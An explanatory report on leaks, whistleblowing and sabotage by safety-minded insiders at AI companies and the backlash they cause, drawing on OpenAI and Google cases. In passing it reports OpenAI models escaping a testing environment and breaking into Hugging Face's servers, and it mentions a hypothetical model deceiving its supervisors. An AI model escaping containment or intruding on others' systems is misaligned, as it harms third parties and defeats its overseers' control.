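# Backlash after safety-motivated leaks and sabotage at AI companies

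## What counts as safety-motivated insider action, and how its effects can be judged

Safety-motivated insider action is leaking or sabotage by people inside an AI company who want to make the technology less dangerous. Most of these people work at a few leading firms, such as Google, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) or Anthropic (the maker of Claude). Some of them believe that advanced AI could kill everyone. If they are right, their employer's secrets are a matter of public safety, and slowing the employer down might benefit the public. But such acts may not help in practice. A leak may prompt regulators to investigate, or only lead the company to tighten its security.

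In November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that new models, still in internal use, were becoming too powerful to use safely, and they accused managers of putting the AI race first, according to Axios reporting relayed by The New Voice of Ukraine in *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Staff can act on such fears without breaching confidentiality, for example by resigning and protesting publicly. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) describes a researcher who quit Anthropic that September and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". A senior colleague publicly agreed.

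### Leaks, whistleblowing and sabotage

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, offices or information. The US government's definition of insider risk, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), includes harm that an insider does to national security "wittingly or unwittingly", so it covers careless employees as well as spies. Safety-motivated insiders are a much smaller group who act mainly to reduce harm from AI, and not for money, a grievance or a foreign state. Outsiders can rarely see motives directly, and people often have several, so deciding who belongs in this group means judging which motive was strongest.

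Leaking is passing confidential information to outsiders without permission. A tester at an AI company would be leaking if she gave a reporter an unpublished report showing that a new model had deceived its supervisors. Whistleblowing is reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, sometimes with legal protection. The tester would be blowing the whistle if she took the report to a state regulator because she believed the company had broken its published safety commitments. A single disclosure can be both a leak and whistleblowing. Sabotage is deliberately damaging or obstructing an organisation's work from within. The tester would commit sabotage if she secretly spoiled the model's training to delay its release. Deliberate neglect may also qualify, since the US cybersecurity agency's guide, which Apollo Research cites, lists "noncompliance with maintenance or IT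 procedures" as sabotage.

Leaks also depend on other people, since they achieve nothing until an editor, a regulator or a legislator reacts, whereas sabotage can work without anyone noticing and is usually more effective that way.

### The missing case

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that an insider sabotaged a leading AI company for safety reasons. Two episodes come fairly close. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one of them, relaying a Chinese news report that an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, sabotaged a model's training. It treats this as an allegation, notes that information is limited, and mentions no safety motive.

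In the other episode, OpenAI found a hidden recorder in one of its conference rooms on 30 September 2026. Prosecutors charged an engineer with intercepting conversations, which is not sabotage, and their complaint gave no purpose for the recordings (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). They argued against bail by citing his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). His lawyer later wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the lawyer was wrong to presume the investigation complete, and on 24 November a judge agreed to release the engineer on a $1 million bond (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026,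 drawing on CNBC). His trial was set for 20 January (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). The motive is unsettled, and neither side's reported arguments concern AI safety.

The lack of a confirmed case of sabotage is weak evidence that none has happened, because a company has little to gain from announcing sabotage by an employee. Even people who want more openness would keep such information from the public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) advises AI companies to send information about insider threats to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public account could help the next malicious insider. The evidence on backlash therefore has to come from leaks, which are public by nature, and from comparable acts at other technology firms and in governments.

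### How security researchers rate the risk

Security researchers take the ideological insider seriously, though without quantifying the risk. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, assessed who might secretly corrupt an AI model. They judged nation-states the most likely attackers and called both insiders and terrorist organisations "moderately likely". They listed ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance as motives for insiders. They reasoned that the threat of prosecution deters insiders somewhat, but that legitimate access makes an attack more feasible for those who try.

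The "moderately likely" rating concerns the corruption of models. It pools all three motives and includes executives who might alter a model to serve their own ends. Banerjee and Aarne left attacks meant to slow AI development outside their scope, though they considered these "quite plausible". A safety-motivated saboteur would most likely want to slow development, so the rating is not an estimate of how often such a person will turn up.

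Delaney and colleagues list "misguided ideological motivations" among the reasons insiders go rogue, along with grievances and espionage. They add that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as people working with a foreign intelligence service. A lone researcher acting out of conscience does not fit that category.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 experts and leaders in industry, government and civil society. It counts insiders among the most significant risks for the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It too mentions ideology, but its examples are North Korean operatives who took remote jobs under stolen identities and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets for China's benefit. The experts ranked government-style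 background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and left them out of the ten most important priorities.

Ideological insiders are a recognised type, but nobody knows how common they are. Defences against spies also catch idealists, and companies have reason to build those defences whether or not any idealist ever acts. This makes it harder to show that a leak caused a crackdown.

### What insiders hope to gain

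The argument for scrutiny begins with the fact that AI companies use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before release, and few outsiders examine the models in that time, as Delaney and colleagues point out. The managers who decide on a release also decide which warnings reach outsiders. In 2026 that arrangement failed at OpenAI. Two employees warned top executives by email that security around the company's models was inadequate, and executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep to the release schedule, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Months later OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

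If that warning had reached a regulator or a newspaper at the time, someone with power over OpenAI might have forced a fix before the break-in. The employees had used the proper channel and it had failed, which is about as good a reason for going outside the company as an insider could have. But this argument relies on hindsight. Warnings that come to nothing don't get reported, so we can't infer from one vindicated email how often a leaker would be right.

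Delay appeals to people who think that controlling AI mostly requires more time. Safety research and legislation lag behind AI systems, and on this view every month that a leading company loses gives researchers and legislators a chance to catch up. Delay also risks less than a premature release, because a company can earn back the money it loses by releasing a safe model late, whereas an uncontrollable model may do irreversible damage. Even a small chance of preventing that damage could therefore outweigh a certain commercial loss.

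This argument depends on what rivals do and which work the insider disrupts. If rivals keep going, the lead passes to another company, perhaps a less careful one. Delaney and colleagues warn that a rogue insider could undermine safety research itself, and delaying that research by a month is worse than causing no delay.

### What they may bring about instead

**Secrecy.** A leak shows managers that too many people could read a document, so they restrict access. They first remove people who don't need it daily, such as researchers on other teams and outside auditors. Fewer people then see the safety evidence, and a flaw that someone who lost access would have caught stays in place. The restrictions can extend well beyond documents. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND on protecting the research ideas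 behind AI models, found that the higher levels of protection limit remote work, travel and communication. RAND explains that a company can keep weights on a secured server, but ideas are also in documents, conversations and people's heads. To protect those ideas, the company has to control who talks to whom.

**Surveillance of staff.** Managers who do not know who leaked have to watch everyone. Some of this surveillance is narrow. ABC News reported that after OpenAI found the recorder, it put a camera in that conference room and filmed the engineer checking the hiding place. OpenAI's search for leakers was broader. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, goes further. It sorts staff into five tiers, with monitoring that ranges from periodic checks to intensive observation of what people do on sensitive systems,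 and restrictions that can outlast the job. This risks a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or work for fear of punishment or suspicion. For example, an engineer who assumes that someone reads her messages may never email a warning to her own boss.

**Distrust in hiring.** Employers cannot know how an applicant will later behave, so they look for signs. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what AI security can learn from the vetting of people, calls pre-employment screening a "pre-trust" measure and notes that a rigorous regime may include psychological assessment. Gekker and colleagues propose that checks for sensitive roles cover social media, debts, foreign contacts and drug use. They do not list opinions about AI as a warning sign, but the fear is that recruiters will add them once a known leaker is found to have posted about AI catastrophe.

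Worry about AI safety would be a poor sign that an applicant will leak. Suppose that 1 in 500 worried applicants would ever leak, compared with 1 in 2,500 of the rest. Worried applicants would then be five times as likely to leak, but a company that rejected all of them would turn away 499 harmless people for each leaker. Many of those people would have wanted to work on safety. Companies also have a reason for restraint because, as Gekker and colleagues caution, overly strict personnel security slows research and puts off talented people.

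**Political discredit.** An opponent of AI regulation can blame one person's act on everyone who shares that person's beliefs, and ask lawmakers why they listen to such people. A lawmaker who wants to look moderate may find it easier to back away from the whole group than to explain how the others differ from that person. This is one form of the radical flank effect, the change in support for a movement's moderates that its extreme members cause. Support can also rise, because a lobbyist for mandatory testing looks reasonable next to a saboteur. Discredit is therefore the least certain of the five harms, and it probably follows sabotage more than leaks, because part of the public admires leaks.

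**Securitization** is the treatment of an issue as a threat to national security, which justifies secrecy and exceptional powers. If an insider harmed a company whose models the government uses or regards as strategic, officials would class the episode with espionage. Security agencies would gain a say over hiring and access, and more of the work would require clearances, which would keep journalists from reporting on it. Much of the groundwork already exists. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the top priority, and the Pentagon has already treated Anthropic as a sabotage risk.

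Some people who fear AI would not count all of this as a loss. Stolen weights are a safety problem too, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*. People who think this way want stronger security and see harm only where it shuts out auditors and critics.

### Tracing an effect to an act

Spying, competition and corporate growth all push AI companies towards secrecy, so a security measure introduced after a leak may already have been planned. Attribution means judging how far an act, rather than something else, caused a later event. Four tests help with this, and they apply to benefits as well as harms.

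- **Timing.** Did the change follow the act, and how closely? A plan that predates the leak cannot have originated with it, although the leak may have hurried it along.
- **Stated reason.** How did the organisation itself explain the change? An explanation counts for more when it is awkward to give. A company that wants to be rid of a critic has every reason to mention a leak.
- **Comparison.** Did similar organisations do the same without any such act? If they did, the act probably added little. This is the most informative test, because it comes closest to showing what would have happened anyway.
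- **Duration.** Did the change last? The answer bears on the size of the effect more than on its cause: a month of locked doors is a small cost, and a reform that lapses is a small gain.

The timing of events fits the claim that a leak led OpenAI to dismiss three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that the news site The Information published an article on 1 September about concerns over how well OpenAI could monitor its latest model, and that news of the dismissals broke on 1 October. But the timing also fits other causes, because METR, the outside research group that OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face break-in, had published its report in late August.

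OpenAI said it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information. It gave no specifics and insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers deny leaking to The Information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. So it is disputed whether anything left the company without permission.

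Testing whether the leak led to the dismissals would require a comparison with another AI company that dismissed staff over their dealings with auditors in the same months, but had no leak. How long any effect lasts can be better judged in 2027, when it should be clear whether outside auditors have kept their access, which the three researchers fear OpenAI will cut. For now, the leak is one of several possible causes of the dismissals, and there is little evidence to favour it. There is more evidence that the dismissals had a chilling effect, since the researchers wrote that the way the company communicated about them was making colleagues "afraid to speak". The researchers have an obvious stake in this claim, and testimony from people still employed at OpenAI would be stronger evidence.

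## Leaks at OpenAI and the company's response

OpenAI has probably had more public trouble with leaks than any other AI company, so its record is useful for studying both the gains from leaks and the backlash against them. In April 2024, it dismissed two researchers over alleged leaking. A month later, leaked documents helped push the company to rewrite its contracts. In 2026, it dismissed three more researchers over alleged leaking.

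### The failed removal of Sam Altman

Part of the mistrust dates from November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors had the power to do this, so it was neither a leak nor sabotage. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, took part. But the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless Altman came back, not least because their shares were likely to be worth millions, and he returned after five days. More business-minded people replaced most of the old directors, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts.

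According to Fortune (2024), Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who left, later argued in The Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself. By then they had no say in how OpenAI was run. Safety-minded staff had lost sympathetic directors, and anyone close to Sutskever now seemed to have backed the losing side.

### Two accounts of one dismissal

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner, whom the headline called an "ally of Sutskever", worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. The Information's source did not make clear what either man was alleged to have leaked.

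Aschenbrenner said in a podcast interview that June, which Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarised, that he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key research secrets. By his account, the company suffered a major security incident a few weeks later, and he sent the memo to some board members. The directors then pressed management about security, management was unhappy with him, and human resources gave him a formal warning.

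OpenAI fired him several months later, after he had shared a document on safety and security with researchers outside the company. He said that sharing it was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time" and that he had removed anything sensitive. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do whatever a human brain can, by 2027 or 2028. He said the company had already published a similar timeline. He also claimed that OpenAI told him outright that the security memo was the reason it was firing him instead of just warning him again.

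OpenAI says it fired him for leaking, and a spokesperson said the security concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article.

OpenAI and Aschenbrenner agree that he passed a document to outsiders, but they disagree about whether it contained secrets and whether the memo counted against him. Each has an interest in its own answer, and no public document settles the matter. The New York Times confirmed that his worry about OpenAI's security had a basis. Early in 2023, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from an employee forum. Executives told staff that April but did not inform the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to have no ties to a foreign government.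 The public learned of the break-in over a year later, from two people who spoke anonymously to the newspaper. Their leak, rather than the one for which OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, brought some scrutiny of the company's security.

Aschenbrenner said that before his dismissal, a lawyer asked him whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing while the board was trying to remove Altman. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. If he remembers the interview correctly, OpenAI was looking into the loyalty of a whole team, and the failed attempt to remove Altman had as much to do with the inquiry as any document did.

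### The exit agreements

The clearest gain from a leak in OpenAI's history came in May 2024. On 17 May, the news site Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. According to a passage from Vox that Willison (2024) quoted that day, even admitting that the agreement existed violated it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* adds that signatories took on unlimited liability for any harm they later did to the company's finances or reputation, so a critical blog post could in principle have ruined its author financially.

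OpenAI's agreement barred signers from mentioning it, so it could stay hidden as long as everyone signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance staff, did not sign. He stood to lose nearly $2 million, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. That was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He wrote about his decision on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI.

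The Vox reporter had seen the agreement itself, so someone had leaked it to her despite its terms, and more documents followed. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign it was not a leak, and he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

OpenAI backed down in six days. On Saturday 18 May, Altman apologised, writing that he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known about the practice. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that on Wednesday Vox published leaked documents suggesting that he had known, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat. Executives took questions from staff the same day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On Thursday OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would never cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed.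 Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI also released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company and dropped the clause from its standard exit papers.

This effect is easier to trace than most in this field because the change came within days, and Altman's explanation was embarrassing to give. OpenAI said it had been working on a fix as quickly as possible, so it may already have been planning to remove the clause. But the arrangement was profitable for the company, and publicity gave it a strong reason to hurry. It is harder to say how much credit belongs to the leaked documents, since Kokotajlo's lawful refusal came first and Altman had apologised before the second batch appeared. The documents did, however, make it much harder for executives to call the clause an oversight.

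The release did not cover people whose agreements also bound OpenAI not to criticise them. OpenAI had threatened both to take back equity and to make it unsellable, but Thursday's promise dealt only with taking it back. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who raise concerns, cites a LessWrong post that counted more than 500 former employees under the agreements and only five publicly confirmed as released. Five is a minimum, since most people have no reason to announce that they are free to criticise a former employer. But anyone still bound may be unable to say so, so outsiders can't tell how many of the others have been released.

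### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the reversal, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the dangers of AI were not yet illegal. Confidentiality agreements also kept them from telling anyone except the companies that might be at fault.

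The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments. Companies should not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding equity. They should set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They should let staff raise concerns in public as long as trade secrets stay protected. The most far-reaching commitment was not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should use it first.

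All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. This is some evidence that people inside OpenAI were afraid even after the company had dropped the threat to their equity.

The letter drew a mixed response. Platformer pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. It predicted that people who already feared AI would feel their fears were confirmed, while sceptics would see more "AI doomers" making dire claims without evidence. The signatories sounded vague without details, but giving them would have meant breaking their agreements and becoming leakers. OpenAI set up a hotline for anonymous concerns, which partly met the letter's second request.

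Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team, had resigned in May, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Kokotajlo estimated in Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the employees who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August. Leike left because he doubted the company's commitment to safety, and others may have had the same reason, so it would be a stretch to call the departures backlash against leaks. But they left fewer people inside who could notice a problem and raise it through proper channels.

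### What California's law protects

In September 2025 California adopted part of what the signatories had asked for when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a transparency law for the most powerful AI systems. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, with stricter duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. In January 2026 OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

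The law, whose text FindLaw reproduces, bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The danger need not involve a broken law, which addresses the gap the signatories had complained about. But a catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model escaping its developer's control (Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the full definition). This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Nobody yet knows how broadly a court would read that phrase, which LawAI notes might cover much of a company's staff or only part of its safety team. Any employee, however, is protected when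 telling the authorities that a developer has violated SB 53, for instance by making materially false statements about its safety measures.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must give the person who reports a concern monthly updates and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a dispute reaches court, the employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. If this rule had existed in 2024 and Aschenbrenner's memo had qualified, OpenAI might have had to prove that the memo made no difference.

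The law gives leakers almost no protection. It covers employees who report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not those who go to journalists or to outside auditors such as METR. It does not cover contractors. LawAI thinks the maximum penalty of $10,000 per violation is too small to deter a large company, although an employee can also sue for damages.

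San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts of the bill protected contractors, advisers and board members, and that most of the narrowing took place between 2 and 5 September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, said that AI companies had pressed its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, to consider the harm that insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. So fear of leaks helped to weaken a law meant to give insiders an alternative to leaking, a less visible form of backlash than a dismissal but one that affects far more people.

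In its announcement, AIWI credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing SB 53, but on the same page it describes the direct link as unknown. The second statement is safer, because Wiener had been working on AI regulation for two years, and his earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have protected nearly everyone who works on AI. A panel of experts convened by Newsom also recommended broad protection. The exit agreements gave supporters a vivid example, and William Saunders, who signed the letter, described them to a US Senate committee in September 2024. But SB 53 does not address threats to take back equity, which is odd if the scandal was its main inspiration.

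### Locked projects and a search for leakers

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises the changes. Under a practice called "tenting", only employees admitted to a project could see its code and data or talk about it with the team. Staff had to scan their fingerprints to enter sensitive labs. Internal systems stayed off the internet unless someone approved a connection, and the company vetted its staff more strictly.

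The work got harder under the restrictions. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", though over time the company gave more people access to the projects they needed. Nobody has shown that the restrictions caused anyone to miss a safety flaw.

OpenAI had other reasons for these measures. It suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of using the output of OpenAI's models to train R1, a rival released in January 2025, and SiliconANGLE relays a report that the changes sped up afterwards. US officials were also warning about Chinese industrial espionage. OpenAI denied that it was responding to any specific incident, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. A company may find it more comfortable to blame foreign rivals than its own employees, which is a reason to be slightly skeptical of OpenAI's explanation.

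The timing makes it more plausible that leaks contributed to the secrecy. OpenAI had already restricted staff access to information about o1 while developing it in 2024, so at least some of the secrecy came before DeepSeek's release. But it also came after the 2023 hack, which would have been reason enough. The Star's article described both OpenAI and Anthropic as already locking down their technical operations in July 2024, even though Anthropic had not just been through a month like OpenAI's May. Leaks by staff may have added to the case for the 2025 measures, but OpenAI would probably have adopted most of them anyway. Aschenbrenner would have had little reason to object, since his memo had asked for stronger protection against theft.

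A February 2026 report is much more directly about leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relied on The Information, said OpenAI's security team was using a special version of ChatGPT to look for the sources of news stories. Staff gave the tool the text of an article about the company's internal affairs. The tool, which had access to internal documents and employees' emails and Slack messages, then pointed to files or channels that contained the published information and listed who could have seen them.

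A company without leaks would have little use for this tool, but safety-motivated leaks may not be what prompted it. Journalists also publish product plans and business gossip, and a security team may care about those just as much. The public knows about the tool only because someone told a reporter, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone with it. Even if it hasn't, the tool gives employees a reason to read fewer internal documents, because anyone who has read a document that later appears in the press may come under suspicion without having leaked anything.

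In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected internally to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to argue for federal protection, because almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. The case is also a useful comparison for the dismissals over alleged leaks, because if OpenAI did punish her for speaking up internally, employees there risked their jobs by dissenting even when they didn't leak.

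The dismissals in the autumn of 2026 hurt OpenAI politically. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) uses them to argue against letting AI companies regulate themselves. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that later in October twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a model paused until independent oversight existed. A harsh reaction to a suspected leak can draw more attention than the leak itself, and in this case the scrutiny that insiders hope for came because of how OpenAI treated its researchers.

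### How often speaking up works

A collection of cases that AIWI published in 2026 seems encouraging. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases of AI safety whistleblowing and published 22, six involving named people and 16 involving anonymous sources. In all six named cases, the person tried internal channels first, and some change at the company followed.

Besides Kokotajlo, the six include Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents; two former Google employees; Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla; and Shane Jones, who warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft updated some safety features but never took the product off the market. AIWI counts both that update and Google's decision to end a search engine project for China as company-level changes. Giving small and large changes equal weight makes a perfect score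 easier to reach.

The bigger problem is how cases got into the collection. A disclosure that changes something attracts reporters, hearings and lawsuits, which produce the public records AIWI relied on, while a warning that a manager buries leaves no such record. People whose disclosures failed may also prefer to stay unknown. Even within the cases AIWI reviewed, six successes out of six are weak evidence about the rest. If none of the other 64 or more led to any change, the success rate would be below 9 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 100 percent. The true rate must lie between those extremes, since at least one of the anonymous cases had large effects. After a leaked Meta document showed that the company let chatbots hold romantic conversations with minors, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation.

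AIWI also did not ask the companies for their side, and changes that followed a disclosure may have had other causes. The collection is better evidence that speaking up can work than of how often it does. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous cases and Elon Musk's company xAI for five. All 16 reached the public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026, and AIWI concludes that anonymous reports now far outnumber public ones. This could be because employees have grown more afraid or because they have more to report.

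### Careers after speaking out

One fear is that AI companies will stop hiring people who worry about AI or have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long been interested in AI risk. The evidence for this is anecdotal, and most of it concerns people who had already spoken out.

Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired after she protested against its dismissal of her colleague Timnit Gebru, said in 2023 that she had been terrified that she would never get another job in technology. San Francisco Public Press, which quotes her, also notes that the AI insiders who testified to Congress or signed the "Right to Warn" letter have continued their careers. Former Meta employees who exposed the company faced years of unemployment. Of the six people AIWI names, three founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account, and one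 still works for the company he criticised. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed.

Aschenbrenner did very well after his dismissal. Two months later he published a long essay on the future of AI that went viral, and he then started a hedge fund based on its argument (Fortune, 2025). Few people could repeat that, and his success doesn't show that another AI company would have welcomed him.

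None of these people describes an employer rejecting an applicant because of views on AI safety. Such a rejection would be hard to document, because employers seldom explain their decisions. OpenAI's stricter vetting might in theory screen for opinions, but reports link it to concerns about espionage. The loyalty questions that Aschenbrenner described come closest to such screening, but he was already an OpenAI employee.

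### Safety research that stays inside

Leaks might also lead companies to publish less of their safety research, and there are signs that they already hold some back. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. According to AIWI, anonymous insiders have accused OpenAI of suppressing internal research on AI's potential economic harms. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that managers at Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company was wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival products.

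These accounts point to competition and reputation as the motives for withholding research, and some research surely stays unpublished only because writing it up takes time. Leaks by staff are barely a factor. Limits on publishing may well encourage leaks, since a researcher who cannot publish a worrying result has one more reason to give it to a journalist.

### The engineer and the hidden recorder

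The engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI in September 2026 pleaded not guilty on 6 November (凤凰网, a Chinese news site, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal). The single charge carries up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said the engineer had been proud to work at OpenAI (Forlini, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, 2026).

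The prosecutors' allegations point away from a safety motive. They say the Saudi government first paid for one-way tickets for the accused employee's wife and baby son, and a member of the Saudi military later booked them on another flight. The defence says the man is a relative by marriage and that she left because of a visa problem. By mid-October, neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence that anything had leaked, as Forlini (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*.

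OpenAI's later security changes mostly concerned one man. Besides putting the camera in the conference room, the company suspended his network access, took back his equipment and restricted where he could go in the building. He still entered the room again on 5 October, according to the FBI. A specialised team that already searched OpenAI's offices for listening devices had found the recorder. When the company announced the arrest, it said it took the protection of its technology, data and people seriously "as a matter of national importance".

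## Google staff leaks over military and Chinese projects

OpenAI rewrote its exit agreements in 2024, which is too recent to tell whether such concessions last. Google made its best-known concessions to staff in 2018, after leaks and protests over two projects. Project Maven used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Dragonfly was a censored search engine for China. The objectors disliked what Google was helping governments to do, and few of them feared that AI would escape human control. Maven is still a fairly close match for safety-motivated action, since its opponents wanted to prevent harm from AI. Dragonfly is less close because its opponents worried mostly about censorship.

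### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 because its drones collected more video than analysts could watch. The software was meant to spot vehicles and other objects in up to 38 categories. Google won a contract that September and tried to hide its role by going through another contractor, ECS Federal, as The Intercept (2018) reported.

Most Google staff learned of the contract from one another. Someone shared information about it on an internal mailing list, and an argument spread through the company. About a week later, on 6 March 2018, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018) made the story public, citing sources who had no permission to speak. Google confirmed its involvement the same day, according to *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (Vanian, 2018). Google said the software flagged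 images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

Employees then protested openly. By mid-May, nearly 4,000 had signed a petition against the contract and about a dozen had resigned. Gizmodo (2018) called the resignations the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision, but saw little sign that the company would give in. More than 700 academics also signed a letter against the project. On 31 May, The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reported that executives had played Maven down to staff as a $9 million contract while privately expecting it to bring in $250 million a year. The next morning, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019.

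Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) relays an account from people at the meeting, who said Greene called the backlash "terrible for the company". An executive has little reason to admit this unless it is true, so pressure very probably changed the decision. It is harder to say which pressure did, but the petition and the resignations probably mattered most, because skilled AI engineers were hard to replace. Executives had probably begun to back down before the leaked emails came out, since the emails appeared only a day before the meeting and Google already planned to publish new AI principles the following week. The leak to Gizmodo brought in academics and reporters, but staff were already arguing about Maven and might well have organised without it.

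The Pentagon continued the project after losing Google as a supplier. The Intercept (2019) reported that another technology company, which Google's own ethics review had approved, took over the work. Stopping one firm may therefore not be enough to delay a technology.

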